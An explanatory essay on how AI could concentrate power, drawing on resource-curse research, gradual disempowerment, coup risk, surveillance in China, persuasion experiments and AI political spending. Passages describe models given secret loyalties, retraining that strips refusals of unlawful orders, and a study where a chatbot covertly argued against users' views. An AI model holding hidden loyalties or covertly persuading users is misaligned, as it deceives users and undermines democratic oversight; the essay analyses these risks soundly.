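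*The Logic of Political Survival* (2003), by Bruce Bueno de Mesquita, Alastair Smith, Randolph Siverson and James Morrow, argues that every ruler depends on a "winning coalition", the supporters whose backing is enough to keep the ruler in office. (This is a different Bueno de Mesquita from the one who modelled the AGI race.) In a dictatorship the coalition may be a few hundred officers and officials, and in a democracy it is a large part of the electorate.

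Suppose a ruler needs the support of a coalition, including army officers and officials, to stay in power. The ruler can divide $1 billion among its members as cash or spend it on clinics worth $500 to every citizen. Cash would give each member $1 million in a coalition of 1,000 but only $200 in a coalition of five million, so clinics are the better choice when the coalition has more than two million members. If AI lets the ruler manage without many of those officers and officials, the coalition shrinks and clinics become a worse way to stay in power.

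Both theories also cover income that does not come from workers. *From Rents to Welfare* (Eibl and Hertog, 2023) summarises the theories' prediction that rulers of oil states will provide fewer public services, because they gain less from economic growth and because healthy, educated citizens are better able to challenge them.

### A ruler decides whether to build schools

Imagine a ruler who wants only money and collects $100 billion a year. A school programme would cost $2 billion a year and raise everybody's wages by 5%, which would also raise wage tax revenue by 5%.

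| Revenue from wage taxes | Extra revenue from schools | Cost | Ruler's gain or loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| $60 billion (60%) | $3 billion | $2 billion | +$1 billion |
| $5 billion (5%) | $0.25 billion | $2 billion | −$1.75 billion |

The ruler builds the schools when wage taxes supply 60% of revenue but not when they supply 5%, because the break-even point is 40%. The ruler could also choose a smaller programme. If spending four times as much on schools only doubles the rise in wages, the most profitable budget is about $1.1 billion a year when the share is 60% and $8 million when it is 5%.

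However, a fall in wage taxes' share of revenue does not by itself remove the financial reason to build schools. If wage taxes still brought in $60 billion and AI added $1,140 billion, wage taxes would again be 5% of revenue. The schools would still bring in $3 billion and cost $2 billion, so a greedy ruler would still build them. The financial reason would disappear if schooling added much less to wages, but finding oil does not directly cause that. An oil ruler who neglects schools must have some other reason, such as incompetence or fear of educated citizens. AI could remove the financial reason because it might push wages down, so on this point the case for an intelligence curse is stronger than the oil comparison it rests on.

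The ruler also wants to stay in office. Suppose the office is worth $20 billion a year to the ruler, and closing the schools would raise the chance of losing it by 10 percentage points. The expected loss is $2 billion, more than the $1.75 billion saved, so the ruler keeps the schools open. If AI surveillance reduces the added risk to 2 points, the expected loss falls to $400 million and the ruler closes them.

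Spending on workers could fall before AI replaces them. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) call this "anticipatory disinvestment" in *Gradual Disempowerment*, a paper on how people could lose influence over society. If training a nurse costs the state $20,000 and brings in $1,000 a year in extra tax over a 40-year career, the state gets back $40,000. If officials expect AI and robots to take over nursing in ten years, they expect to get back only $10,000. They might cut the training even if the forecast turns out to be wrong.

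### Oman, Equatorial Guinea and Norway

Oil states are the closest thing to a test of these predictions. Eibl and Hertog compare two that turned out very differently, Oman and Equatorial Guinea. Both were desperately poor around 1970, and each was then ruled by a single autocrat for decades. Both received slightly more than $8,000 per person a year in resource rents between 1995 and 2014.

| Deaths per 1,000 live births | 1971 | 2010 | Fall |
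|---|---|---|---|
| Oman (child mortality) | 159 | 9 | 94% |
| Equatorial Guinea (infant mortality) | 263 | 109 | 59% |

Child mortality normally counts deaths up to age five, while infant mortality counts only those in the first year, so comparing the two figures makes Equatorial Guinea's result look better than it was. Most of its people remained in abject poverty while the president's small circle controlled the oil money.

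Oman began in much the same way. After oil was discovered in the mid-1960s, Sultan Said refused to share the proceeds. In 1968 he budgeted 75% for defence, 1.3% for health and 0.8% for education. He told British diplomats, "This is why you lost India, you educated the people."

Then a rebellion in the south grew into a movement that wanted to take over the whole country. In July 1970 Said's son Qaboos, backed by Britain, overthrew him. Government spending more than doubled by 1971, and the number of schools rose from 3 in 1970 to 68 in 1973. Oil paid for this and for higher military spending. By 1976 the government had defeated the rebels.

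Eibl and Hertog conclude that rulers of oil-rich states become generous to their people when an organised movement threatens to seize the central government. Regional separatists don't have this effect, since national schools and clinics are unlikely to win them over. In a global statistical comparison, oil-rich states that faced such a movement had secondary school enrolment 15 percentage points higher over the next 15 years than those that did not. The results for primary school enrolment were mixed. Oman was also unusual, because British advisers had pressed for development there for years.

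If fear made Oman's ruler generous, an AI-equipped ruler with nothing to fear might behave more like Said. *The Intelligence Curse* makes this argument and adds that a ruler can take back whatever a revolt has won. Oman is evidence against the second claim, because its public services kept improving for more than 30 years after the rebels lost. Eibl and Hertog suggest that welfare programmes tend to last because cutting them gives opponents something to rally around. But that protection also depends on opponents being able to cause trouble for the ruler.

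When Norway found oil, it already had free elections, an able civil service and little corruption, so it did not need a revolt. Its oil fund is now worth over $1.7 trillion, or more than $300,000 per citizen. Drago and Laine take Norway as proof that good institutions can break the resource curse, but they doubt that many countries could copy it. They note that freedom declined worldwide in 2024 for the 19th year in a row.

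Masi and Ricciuti (2019), in *The heterogeneous effect of oil discoveries on democracy*, tested whether earlier democracy protects a country. For each of 12 developing countries, they built a comparison from similar countries that had not had the same oil event. Spain made up 88% of the comparison for Colombia, for example. They followed democracy scores after the year oil discoveries peaked.

Most countries ended up less democratic than their comparisons. Cameroon scored −4 on a democracy scale from −10 to 10, while its comparison suggested it would otherwise have scored 6. Only India and Colombia had been strongly democratic beforehand, and chance could explain any change in either.

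This study shows that most states were less democratic after finding oil than they would otherwise have been. *The Intelligence Curse* reports it as showing that they became less democratic than before, but Vietnam's score, for instance, did not change, while its comparison moved towards democracy. Two countries, or three with Norway, which was not in the study, are thin evidence that democracy protects against this effect.

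### Whether oil harms democracy at all

Researchers still disagree about how oil wealth affects democracy. In *What Have We Learned about the Resource Curse?*, Ross (2013) reviews the literature and finds robust evidence that oil helps autocracies last. By his count, no country with high oil and gas income had successfully become democratic since 1960. It is much less clear whether oil also weakens existing democracies, partly because few of them have much oil.

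The usual explanation is that governments face fewer demands from taxpayers when they don't need taxes. Ross cites a field experiment in Indonesia by Paler that supports this. The group that experienced taxation monitored public officials more closely than the group that experienced a windfall.

In *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?* (2011), Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo challenged the idea of a resource curse, in which income from natural resources promotes authoritarian rule. They suspected that oil and dictatorship appeared together because of lasting features of each country, not because oil caused dictatorship. They used data going back to 1800 to track how each country changed as its resource income changed, and found no tendency for higher resource income to lead to authoritarian rule.

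*The Big Oil Change* (Andersen and Ross, 2014) reanalysed the same data and found that the result held only until the 1970s. Before then, foreign companies kept most of the profit from poorer countries' oil. During the 1970s, governments took over the oil industry and began collecting the profit themselves. Between 1940 and 1980, countries with and without much oil became democratic at almost the same rate. After 1980, countries without much oil became democratic at more than twice the rate of countries with it.

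In *Rethinking the Resource Curse*, Smith and Waldner argue that any curse is largely confined to the monarchies of the Arabian Peninsula. Some of these are tiny states that might not have survived without oil. Larger neighbours absorbed similar monarchies that had no oil, so these are missing from the data, which makes oil and monarchy look more closely connected than they are. Latin American oil producers, by contrast, have become democratic since the early 1980s, and Smith and Waldner think oil may even have helped some new democracies to last.

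Guyana's recent history also fits the resource curse badly. The country discovered huge offshore oil deposits in 2015, and oil now supplies over 37% of government revenue. In 2020 the ruling party lost an election and refused to leave office for five months. *Ballots over Barrels* (Swenson and Schmoll, 2026) attributes this to winner-take-all elections in an ethnically divided country and to parties that were never firmly committed to democracy. An earlier president had suspended parliament in 2014, before the discovery. However, the study covers only the first years of the boom, and growing oil income may take longer to change how a government rules.

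The evidence on living standards is also disputed. Most studies link resource wealth to worse health and education, but Eibl and Hertog point out that many compare oil states with other countries of the same income. Oil raises a country's measured income, so these studies in effect compare a poor country that struck oil with one that became rich through industry. The few studies that avoid this problem find that resources improve health and education on average.

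Overall, this research moderately supports the claim that oil income helps some autocrats stay in power. It gives little support to the claims that oil turns established democracies into dictatorships or usually makes people worse off.

### How far AI resembles oil

A resource curse from AI could be worse than one from oil. Oil runs out, or buyers switch to something else, so Saudi Arabia has a reason to develop other industries that need skilled people. A state that relies on AI may have less reason to do this because AI keeps improving. An oil state also needs soldiers, police and clerks, but AI could eventually do much of their work.

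Even Norway gets about 70% of its state revenue from sources other than oil, and most Norwegians do work that their employers need. No democracy has yet had to look after a population whose work was worth almost nothing, so Norway's success is less useful for predicting the effects of AI than it seems.

Other differences make AI less dangerous than oil. Most of the leading developers are in a country that already holds competitive elections, and their income does not go directly to a ruler as oil money often does. If developers compete, much of the gain may reach customers as lower prices. A legislature can also tax AI companies and pay the money to citizens, as long as voters can still replace legislators who refuse.

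Retired people have political influence through their votes even though they no longer work. American Social Security pays out more than $1 trillion a year, mostly to people who have left the labour force for good, and politicians rarely dare to cut their benefits because pensioners vote in large numbers. This is strong evidence against the idea that governments look after only those who produce something. But younger workers, on whom the government depends, also support pensions because they expect to need them, so it is less clear how secure pensions would be if nobody worked.

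Generosity would also be much cheaper relative to income in a rich AI economy. Paying 340 million Americans $20,000 a year each would cost $6.8 trillion, about 21% of today's national income. If the economy grew tenfold, the same payments would cost about 2%, and a ruler would need only a little kindness toward the public, or a little fear of it, to make them. Under the curse, people could therefore live comfortably but depend on a decision they can no longer influence.

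A tax on AI might fund payments to citizens, but it might also give the government an income that does not depend on them. Andersen and Ross argue that oil likewise helped autocrats most after their governments began to collect the profits. Kulveit and colleagues warn that a government with such an income would gain economic leverage over its citizens, because it could stop their payments. A tax may still be the better choice, because if developers kept the money, citizens would depend on companies they cannot vote out. The risk to citizens also depends greatly on whether they have a legal right to the payments or receive them at the government's discretion.

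The oil evidence suggests that autocracies are most at risk, since oil income has done most to help rulers who already faced few limits. Established democracies have much better prospects, provided that their elections and courts still work when AI income becomes large.

### Losing influence without anyone intending it

*The Intelligence Curse* argues that governments and companies that no longer depend on workers would neglect people because they have a financial incentive to. According to *Gradual Disempowerment*, this could happen without anyone intending it, and even the owners of AI could lose control.

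Kulveit and colleagues argue that people keep the economy, the state and culture working roughly in their interests in two ways. They exert some influence deliberately, by voting, boycotting companies or going on strike. They also have influence because these systems cannot run without them. A café serves what its customers like because they have wages to spend, and a government avoids giving some cruel orders because its police officers might refuse to carry them out. AI could remove this second kind of influence even if nobody votes to abolish it.

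A hypothetical haulage company shows how this might happen. Its directors let an AI system choose suppliers because it decides in seconds and usually gets a better price. A competitor whose directors insist on reviewing every contract loses business. The directors then let the system set prices, and later plan investments. After ten years they approve plans they cannot evaluate, using summaries written by another AI system. Operator alignment has succeeded at every stage, because each system has done what its operator asked. Yet the directors no longer meaningfully run the company.

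Kulveit and colleagues expect such changes to reinforce each other. Companies that profit from replacing people can spend some of that profit on lobbying and shaping public opinion, which leads to looser rules and more profit. Governments adopt AI because they fear falling behind other governments. Normally the state restrains companies and public opinion restrains the state, but these checks fail if all three are shifting in the same direction.

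The paper distinguishes two outcomes. In relative disempowerment, people may be richer than today but direct a shrinking share of economic activity. In absolute disempowerment, they struggle to meet basic needs because AI-run businesses outbid them for land and energy. If an acre earns $500 a year as a wheat field and a data centre developer offers $5,000 for it, the owner has a reason to stop growing wheat. Millions of such sales would raise the price of bread.

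The most serious objection is that people can delegate work without losing control. Shareholders already rely on managers whose decisions they can't check, and voters rely on civil servants, but they keep control because they can dismiss people when results are bad. AI might even make keeping control easier. A voter with a reliable AI adviser could learn how a 900-page bill would affect her, which hardly any voter can find out today. Kulveit and colleagues reply that checking AI with more AI leaves people dependent on systems they do not understand, and that knowing about a problem does not give anyone the power to fix it.

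Critics can also question how strong competition is. Governments have banned child labour and protected farmers even when this raised costs, and their countries did not collapse. A government could similarly require human directors to make certain decisions. This objection is strongest for domestic industries and weakest for armies, where a slower decision could lose a war.

The paper's argument about the state also uses rentier states as an example, so the doubts about the oil evidence apply here too. It argues that people would lose influence but doesn't establish how quickly. A loss over 50 years would leave time for a dozen American presidential elections, while one over five years might leave time for only one. Kulveit and colleagues propose tracking the loss with measures such as AI's share of national income and the proportion of major company decisions that AI makes. Without such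 figures, it is hard to tell gradual disempowerment from ordinary automation.

### Would companies run out of customers?

A popular objection is that companies would have to keep paying people out of self-interest, because if nobody earns wages, nobody can buy what the machines make.

A single company has little reason to keep its workers just because they are also customers. Suppose it employs 10,000 people at $60,000 each and can replace them with AI at $20,000 each. It would save $400 million a year and, if its workers spent 2% of their pay on its products, lose $12 million in sales. It replaces them, and so does every other company in the same position, even if they would all have sold more by keeping their workers.

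The income does not disappear, either. Drago and Laine argue that an economy can run on demand from the owners of AI, chips and land. One owner may want a colony on Mars, while a government may want more weapons and a developer more data centres. Companies would sell to each other, to governments and to the rich.

Suppose a country has an income of $100 billion, of which workers receive $55 billion and owners $45 billion. AI then doubles the country's income to $200 billion, but workers receive only $10 billion. Their wages would buy 82% less than before. Supermarkets and cafés would lose business, while companies that build rockets and power stations would grow.

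Consumer spending does not have to follow wages closely. In the United States, the labour share of income has fallen since 2001, yet Kulveit and colleagues note that consumer spending has stayed at around 70% of GDP. Households also spend income from shares, pensions and government payments, and some borrow. But the fall in the labour share has been modest, so it is weak evidence of what would happen if wages nearly vanished.

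The objection is stronger as a warning about the transition. Rich people save more of each extra dollar than poor people. If wages fell quickly and owners saved what they no longer paid workers without investing it in anything new, sales would drop and companies would cut production. A central bank could lower interest rates to encourage investment, and the government could spend more. Those measures might end the slump, but they would not necessarily return the money to workers.

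Companies that sell to ordinary households would also have a selfish reason to support payments to those households, especially if somebody else paid the tax. A supermarket chain, for example, would gain if the government taxed AI developers and gave the money to the chain's shoppers. Such companies are large employers today and have a lot of political influence, but they would have much less influence if they waited until their customers had no money.

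## How AI multiplies the power of those who already have it

AI is a force multiplier, meaning it lets the same people or money achieve much more. A company or an army that needs fewer people can do more with the money and authority it already has. AI makes money more useful, because money can buy AI labour, and it makes a large number of willing people less useful, because AI can do what they do. This changes the balance of power, which would stay the same if AI multiplied everyone's abilities equally.

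Suppose a property company has $6 million to campaign for a new planning law. A residents' movement opposes the law with $120,000 and 5,000 volunteers. One AI campaigner achieves as much as one person, and both sides can buy as many as they like at the same price.

| Yearly cost of a paid campaigner | Company's campaigners | Residents' campaigners | Who has more |
|---|---|---|---|
| $60,000 (a person) | 100 | 5,002 | Residents, 50 to 1 |
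| $12,000 (AI) | 500 | 5,010 | Residents, 10 to 1 |
| $1,000 (AI) | 6,000 | 5,120 | Company, 1.2 to 1 |
| $120 (AI) | 50,000 | 6,000 | Company, 8 to 1 |

If M is the company's budget, m the residents' budget, V the number of volunteers and p the price of a campaigner, the company's advantage is

M/(pV + m)

As the price falls towards zero, the volunteers matter less and less, and the company's advantage approaches the ratio of the two budgets, M/m, which here is 50 to 1. The example assumes that the 50,000th campaigner is as useful as the first, though in practice voters would stop listening long before that.

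The ability to copy AI models also favours large organisations. A company's best negotiator can attend only one meeting at a time, but the company can run thousands of copies of a model that negotiates well. If it spends $1 million adapting and testing a negotiating agent and then uses it in 10,000 deals, the preparation costs $100 per deal. A small business that spent the same amount and used the agent in ten deals would pay $100,000 per deal.

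AI also earns more for investors who already have more money. If an AI adviser raises investment returns by one percentage point, someone with $10,000 gains $100 a year and a fund with $10 billion gains $100 million. If the advice costs $500 a year, only the fund would profit from buying it.

### Turning money into talent

Rudolf Laine argued in "Capital, AGI, and Human Ambition" (2024) that money has always been hard to turn into talent. Rich people often can't tell who is good at a job they don't understand. The best people are few and can't be duplicated, and many won't drop their own projects for a salary. In 1903 the Wright brothers, who were bicycle makers, flew an aeroplane before Samuel Langley's well-funded project could. Venture capitalists give large sums to unknown founders because money can't substitute for the founders' work.

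Laine expects AI to remove the obstacles to finding and hiring talented people. Once one AI researcher proves capable, anyone who can pay for the chips can run a thousand copies, none of which has a project of its own to pursue instead. An investor could start hundreds of companies run by AI without finding a single founder. People without money would then lose the usual ways to rise, such as starting a company or making a discovery. Laine thinks politics might change least, because voters probably want human politicians.

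As a result, wealth at the time AI arrived would decide who had influence for generations. Laine does not expect wealth to even out later, and cites *The Great Leveler*, a history of inequality, which found that large reductions in inequality in the past came from wars, revolutions, collapsing states and epidemics. Everyone might still live comfortably, but Laine worries that hardly anyone could change anything.

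Critics have disputed both the evidence and the conclusion. Laine's main modern example is Jeff Bezos's rocket company Blue Origin, which started two years before SpaceX and fell far behind it, even though Laine describes it as better funded. One critic replied that SpaceX never had less money than Blue Origin. If the critic is right, the comparison is weak evidence on whether talent can beat money.

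Other critics point out that rich companies often lose even when they have the talent. Google invented the transformer, the design behind today's language models, and had its own chips, data centres and billions of users, yet OpenAI and Anthropic overtook it. Laine could answer that small companies win by attracting better people, an advantage they would lose once AI can do the work. But Google already employed many of the best researchers. If it fell behind because its managers were cautious or wanted to protect the search business, a million AI employees might not have saved it.

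If AI makes talent cheap for everyone, success will depend on some other scarce thing, which might be land, electricity, a government permit or customers' trust. Money can buy land and electricity, but it buys trust less reliably. Wealth also stays powerful only while somebody enforces the owner's claim to it. A government could tax, dilute or seize capital, in ways that differ between a bank deposit, a share in an AI developer and a nuclear power station.

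A further reply, that a bigger fortune would buy little extra comfort in a very rich world, addresses worries about living standards but not Laine's worry about influence. A person who owned half a planet would hardly live worse than one who owned a whole planet. But if two people want different laws, the one with ten times as much money may get their way even though both have everything they need.

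### More agents and better agents

The very rich may also get better AI than everyone else. *Agentic Inequality* (Sharp, Bilgin and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes three sources of unequal gains: whether people can use an agent at all, how good it is, and how many they can run.

The quality of an AI agent depends on its speed, reliability, suitability for the job and access to tools, as well as its intelligence. An aggressive agent is better suited to haggling, for example, and an agent that can book a patient's operation is more useful than one that can only give advice. Hospitals, banks and software platforms decide which agents may connect to their systems, so they can make one person's agent more useful than another's even when both run on the same model.

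Running many agents helps because they can try different approaches at the same time. If one attempt at a hard problem succeeds 5% of the time, 20 independent attempts succeed at least once 64% of the time, and 100 attempts do so 99% of the time. Adding agents helps less when they are too alike, because they make the same mistakes. Sharp and colleagues cite experiments in which varied teams outperformed larger groups of similar agents. Several weaker agents sometimes beat one stronger agent, which helps people who cannot afford the best model.

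Earlier technologies also gave rich users better tools, but Sharp and colleagues argue that agents differ because they act for their owners and compete directly with one another. When a car buyer's agent bargains with a dealer's agent, the better agent may win several hundred dollars for its owner. If the dealer's agent has handled 100,000 sales and the buyer's agent has never bought a car from that dealer, the buyer is at a disadvantage even if both agents use the same model.

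Equal access to AI can also produce unequal results because people differ in what they can do with its advice. Nicholas Otis and colleagues gave small-business owners in Kenya an AI adviser in a field experiment cited by Sharp and colleagues. Owners whose businesses had been doing well benefited, while those who had been struggling did worse.

People with few alternatives may come to depend most on AI agents. A rich company whose AI supplier raises prices can hire lawyers or switch to another model, but a disabled person who relies on a free agent to deal with the benefits office may have no other help.

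### When fewer people can refuse

Some plans need other people to carry them out, so money and clever advice are not enough. In August 1991, Soviet officials tried to take power from Mikhail Gorbachev. An elite unit refused to storm the Russian parliament building, and the coup collapsed within three days.

Suppose a plan needs 20 people, and each refuses with a probability of 10%. All of them comply with a probability of

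0.9^20 = 12%

If machines that never refuse replace 15 of them, the plan needs only five people, and the probability rises to

0.9^5 = 59%

So a plan that would usually have failed now usually goes ahead, although the remaining five people are as principled as before.

The calculation assumes that each person decides independently, which people rarely do. Suppose all 20 watch one respected officer and copy whatever she does. The chance that everyone complies is then 90% whether there are 20 people or five, so the machines make no difference. Most real groups fall between these cases, because people can be encouraged to refuse when they see someone else refuse, or frightened into complying when they see someone arrested.

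Leaders can replace people who refuse orders. In 1989 General Xu Qinxian refused to lead his troops against the protesters in Beijing. The authorities imprisoned him, and other commanders carried out the orders. Suppose a plan needs 20 people, each with a 10% chance of refusing. If the leader can replace each refuser once, with someone equally likely to refuse, the plan goes ahead 82% of the time. Refusal is therefore most likely to stop a plan when replacements are scarce or when finding them takes long enough for opponents to act.

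Smaller groups can also keep a plan secret more easily. If each participant has a 2% chance of exposing it, a group of 20 exposes it about 33% of the time and a group of five about 10%.

Machines need not obey every order, however. If 15 copies of one model replace 15 of the 20 people a plan needs, the copies will probably all make the same choice. If any refusal stops the plan, the model refuses unlawful orders 95% of the time, and each of the five remaining people independently refuses 10% of the time, the plan goes ahead about 3% of the time, compared with about 12% with 20 people. But whoever can retrain the model can remove the refusals from all 15 copies at once, instead of having to persuade 15 people separately. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei expects trained soldiers to be more likely than a fully automated drone army to object to unlawful orders.

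Refusing orders is not always good. Police officers can also refuse lawful orders from an elected government, such as an order to investigate their own colleagues. An obedient AI workforce would help such a government carry out the reforms that voters chose, but it would also help the next government, whatever its aims.

### Coups and other abuses of power

Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar examined the most extreme misuse in "AI-Enabled Coups", a 2025 report for Forethought. They argue that AI could let a small group seize power even in an established democracy, and identify three risk factors:

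- Institutions replace people with AI that is loyal to their leaders. Officers and civil servants owe their loyalty to a constitution as well as to a superior, but an institution could deploy AI that answers only to the person at the top.
- AI has secret loyalties. Someone with enough control over a model's development might make it serve them while it appears to serve its customers. If armies and ministries then adopted it, nobody else would know whom it served.
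- A few people have exclusive access to the most capable AI. The leaders of a company or government project could use it for strategy, persuasion and weapons research while everyone else had nothing comparable.

Heads of state, military leaders and the heads of AI developers are best placed to exploit these conditions. Aligning an AI with its operator does not protect against an operator who is trying to seize power.

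The argument depends on how far governments automate their armed forces and on whether one developer gets well ahead of the rest. A president who still needs 10,000 human soldiers has to persuade them, and a developer can't rely on surprise if its rivals have equally good models. Secret loyalties are harder to judge because nobody has shown how often inspectors would find one in a model as large as those now in use.

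Amodei, in *The Adolescence of Technology*, ranks the possible abusers by how much they worry him:

1. The Chinese Communist Party, because it combines advanced AI, an autocratic government and an existing surveillance state.
2. Democracies with advanced AI, which need it for defence but might turn it on their own citizens. Few people are needed to operate it, so it could bypass the usual safeguards.
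3. Undemocratic countries that host large data centres. They can't build the best models, but might seize the computers that run them.
4. AI companies, which have the models, the expertise and contact with millions of users, but lack a state's legitimacy and infrastructure.

Amodei heads a company in the fourth group that sells to governments in the second, so he has an interest in this ranking. He admits that the topic is awkward for him and wants closer scrutiny of companies like his own. Putting companies last is reasonable because a company that built a private army would quickly attract attention. But the ranking leaves out alliances between groups. A developer and a head of government could each supply what the other lacks, and Amodei himself wants limits on the ties between companies and the state.

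### Surveillance and repression

The best evidence that AI helps a government keep control comes from China. *AI-tocracy* (Beraja, Kao and colleagues, 2023) compared records of local unrest with police purchases of facial-recognition software. When unrest in a prefecture rose by one standard deviation (a measure of typical variation), purchases rose by about 0.2 standard deviations in the next quarter.

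Unrest and purchases might both rise for some other reason, such as rapid economic growth. To check this, the researchers used weather, which police departments can't control. Weather conditions can make people more or less likely to protest, especially on days when protests are happening elsewhere in China. Unrest that resulted from the weather also led to more purchases, and the estimated effect was larger, at 0.35 to 0.38 standard deviations.

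The purchases seem to have reduced protests. Weather that usually sets off protests set off fewer in places where police already had more facial recognition. Facial-recognition software that other government departments had bought made no such difference, which suggests that police use explains the result, rather than local wealth or an interest in technology. However, the unrest records rely on media reports, so the software would look more effective than it was if police with better surveillance also kept more protests out of the news.

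Police departments that bought more of the software later hired fewer staff and shifted towards skilled desk jobs. This is a small example of how AI can make it harder to block an order by refusing it, since fewer officers have to agree to carry it out.

Repression also helped the suppliers. Two years after winning their first police contract in a place with recent unrest, companies had produced about 49% more software than they otherwise would have, including products for ordinary businesses. They also became about three times as likely to start exporting. Both the government, which gained control, and the companies, which gained customers, had a reason to continue. Beraja and colleagues caution that AI is only one part of China's coercive power and does not mainly explain the country's political stability.

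In later work on exports, the same economists found that autocracies and weak democracies were especially likely to buy Chinese surveillance AI in years of domestic unrest. These purchases coincided with declines in the quality of the countries' institutions. This is a correlation, and governments might buy surveillance tools because they were already becoming more repressive.

Police can use facial recognition to identify who was in a street. More capable AI could also read messages and estimate how people feel about the government. Amodei points out that in the United States it might be constitutional for the government to record all conversations in public places, and that AI could use the recordings to map citizens' loyalties. Such surveillance would affect people before they gathered, but nobody has measured how much it would reduce protest.

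### Persuasion

Governments and companies that cannot force people may still persuade them. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) tested AI against amateurs, professional canvassers and elite debaters, including four world champions. People rated their agreement with a policy from 0 to 100 before and after discussing it by text for about 14 minutes.

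AI moved participants 4.6 points further than elite debaters did, even though the debaters had chosen the topics and been paid for about eight hours of preparation. Another eight hours of coaching against the AI did not close the gap. In a separate test with real money, AI raised more than three times as much for Save the Children as canvassers from a firm that had collected for the charity for years.

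AI's advantage came from how quickly it wrote and how much information it gave. An AI message averaged 294 words and appeared in under a second, while debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. When the researchers limited AI to the debaters' pace and length, it did no better than the coached debaters. Persuasion rose with the number of factual claims, whether or not they were true, and people could hardly tell when their partner was making false claims.

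Among people surveyed again five to ten months later, AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the effect of human persuaders was no longer detectable.

Political campaigns are bad at persuading people, so even a weak method could be an improvement. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) compared seven leading models with standard campaign advertisements in surveys of 19,145 people. The models were more persuasive than the advertisements, with Claude the most persuasive and Grok the least. But paid survey participants have agreed to talk, while most voters would ignore a stranger's message, whether a person or a machine had written it.

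*Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Kalla, 2026) reports an experiment closer to ordinary use, in which 3,160 people were given a chatbot for eight weeks. For some of them, it quietly argued against their view on an economic policy whenever the subject came up. This moved opinion by the equivalent of one percentage point, compared with 21 points for a single openly persuasive conversation. Kalla concludes that survey experiments probably overstate the danger to democracy, because chatbot users don't have to sit through an argument.

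The small effect matters more for a developer than for a campaign, because a developer reaches so many people. If a campaign sends a million messages and 2% of recipients agree to an open conversation, a 21-point shift changes about 4,200 answers. A chatbot with 50 million users that shifted opinion by one point would change 500,000. This rough comparison assumes that the result applies to other people and topics, and that nobody discovers the manipulation. Thousands of employees, researchers and journalists examine these products, and a developer that was caught could lose much of its business. A ruler who controlled both the chatbot and the press would face less of this risk.

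Hackenburg and colleagues describe a related risk when both sides of a contest have the same AI. The company that supplies it could decide which positions its model will argue for, so it would have power over both sides even if campaigners had equal access.

AI persuasion has shown little sign of changing events so far. Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, published two weeks after the American midterm elections, argues that the persuasive effects found in studies have not appeared in the real world. Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet*, likewise warns that the ability to persuade may be hard to turn into real influence. Covert campaigns are difficult to observe, so the lack of recorded cases does not prove there have been none. But if they were shifting millions of votes, unexpected results would probably have appeared somewhere.

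### Money in politics

AI companies and their investors can influence laws more directly by paying lobbyists and supporting candidates. In 2025 Meta spent about $26 million on lobbying the federal government. OpenAI and Anthropic each spent about $3 million, up from less than $2 million the year before.

Much larger sums went into the 2026 elections. These are the main commitments that donors and political groups had announced by February 2026:

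| Source of the money | Amount | Aim |
|---|---|---|
| Leading the Future, whose backers include the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman | $125 million | Elect candidates who favour light regulation and a single national standard |
| Meta's own political groups | $65 million | Elect state politicians friendly to the AI industry |
| Anthropic's gift to Public First Action | $20 million | Support candidates who favour AI safeguards |

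The three total $210 million, about 2% of what all campaigns spent on the 2022 federal midterm elections. This is cheap for the donors. Anthropic earned $20 million in revenue every three hours in the third quarter of 2026. If a favourable law were worth $10 billion to an industry, and spending $200 million raised its chance of passing by three percentage points, the donors would expect to gain $100 million after costs.

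The money's effect is less certain. A 2018 meta-analysis of 49 field experiments by Joshua Kalla and David Broockman found that contact from campaigns had, on average, almost no effect on whom people voted for in general elections. Money may do more in primaries, where voters know less about the candidates, and it can influence politicians who fear becoming the next target. Leading the Future's first target was Alex Bores, a New York legislator who had sponsored an AI safety law. Other legislators would have noticed that choice however his race ended.

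The cryptocurrency industry offers a precedent. In 2024 its political groups spent about $40 million against Senator Sherrod Brown of Ohio, a critic of the industry, and he lost. The next Congress passed a law the industry wanted. But Donald Trump won Ohio by 11 points that year, so Brown might have lost anyway.

Amodei worries about the size of personal fortunes as well as donations. John D. Rockefeller's wealth peaked at about 2% of American GDP, a share that would be worth $600 billion today. Elon Musk already had around $700 billion when Amodei wrote, before AI had replaced many workers. Amodei also thinks that the importance of data centres to economic growth ties the government's interests to the industry's and makes companies reluctant to criticise the government. Anthropic criticised it anyway, and its valuation rose more than sixfold in the following year, although its later dispute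 with the Pentagon showed that criticism could cost a company money.

### Why AI might help outsiders more

Powerful people already have experts. A landlord with 5,000 flats has a lawyer, while a tenant who wants to recover a $2,000 deposit would have to pay $3,000 for one. If AI gives her good legal help for $20, the claim becomes worth making. The landlord gains much less from AI, because it adds less for someone who already has a lawyer. A village without a doctor or a small charity without a fundraiser would likewise gain more than one that already has that help.

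Several workplace studies support this argument. Erik Brynjolfsson, Danielle Li and Lindsey Raymond studied more than 5,000 customer-service workers and found that an AI assistant helped them solve about 15% more problems per hour on average. The least experienced workers gained the most, while the best gained almost nothing. Amodei reports that teams of a few people now run businesses with hundreds of millions of dollars in revenue. A founder who once needed rich investors to pay for 200 employees may no longer need those investors.

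Open-weight models give these abilities to more people. If they stay about six months behind the best models, an activist will have in six months what a government has today. Cheap persuasion would also help small campaigns, and Hackenburg and colleagues suggest that it could leave voters better informed if the claims were accurate.

Rivals also restrain one another. Anthropic funds political efforts that oppose those of Leading the Future, and a developer that abused its users would lose them to competitors. Governments, courts and companies want different things, so it is hard for all of them to form an alliance and even harder for them to keep it secret.

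Institutions adapt slowly. Armies take years to buy new equipment, courts still require human judges, and a ruler can't replace a police force quickly. This gives voters, journalists and officials time to notice what is happening and object.

This case is convincing for many everyday problems, but it depends on the kind of contest. The tenant has to meet a fixed standard by showing that the law entitles her to her deposit, and a better lawyer for the landlord may not change that. In an auction, an election or a lawsuit over an unclear contract, each side has to beat the other, so a good-enough agent may lose to a better one or to a thousand copies of itself.

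Open weights give people a model but not the computers to run it at scale. An activist with $1,000 to spend on computing can run a few agents for a while, but a ministry with $1 billion can run a million times as many. Rivalry between powerful actors does not always protect everyone else. Amodei argues that several states with equally strong AI could deter each other from conquest while each repressed its own people, who would have no comparable AI.

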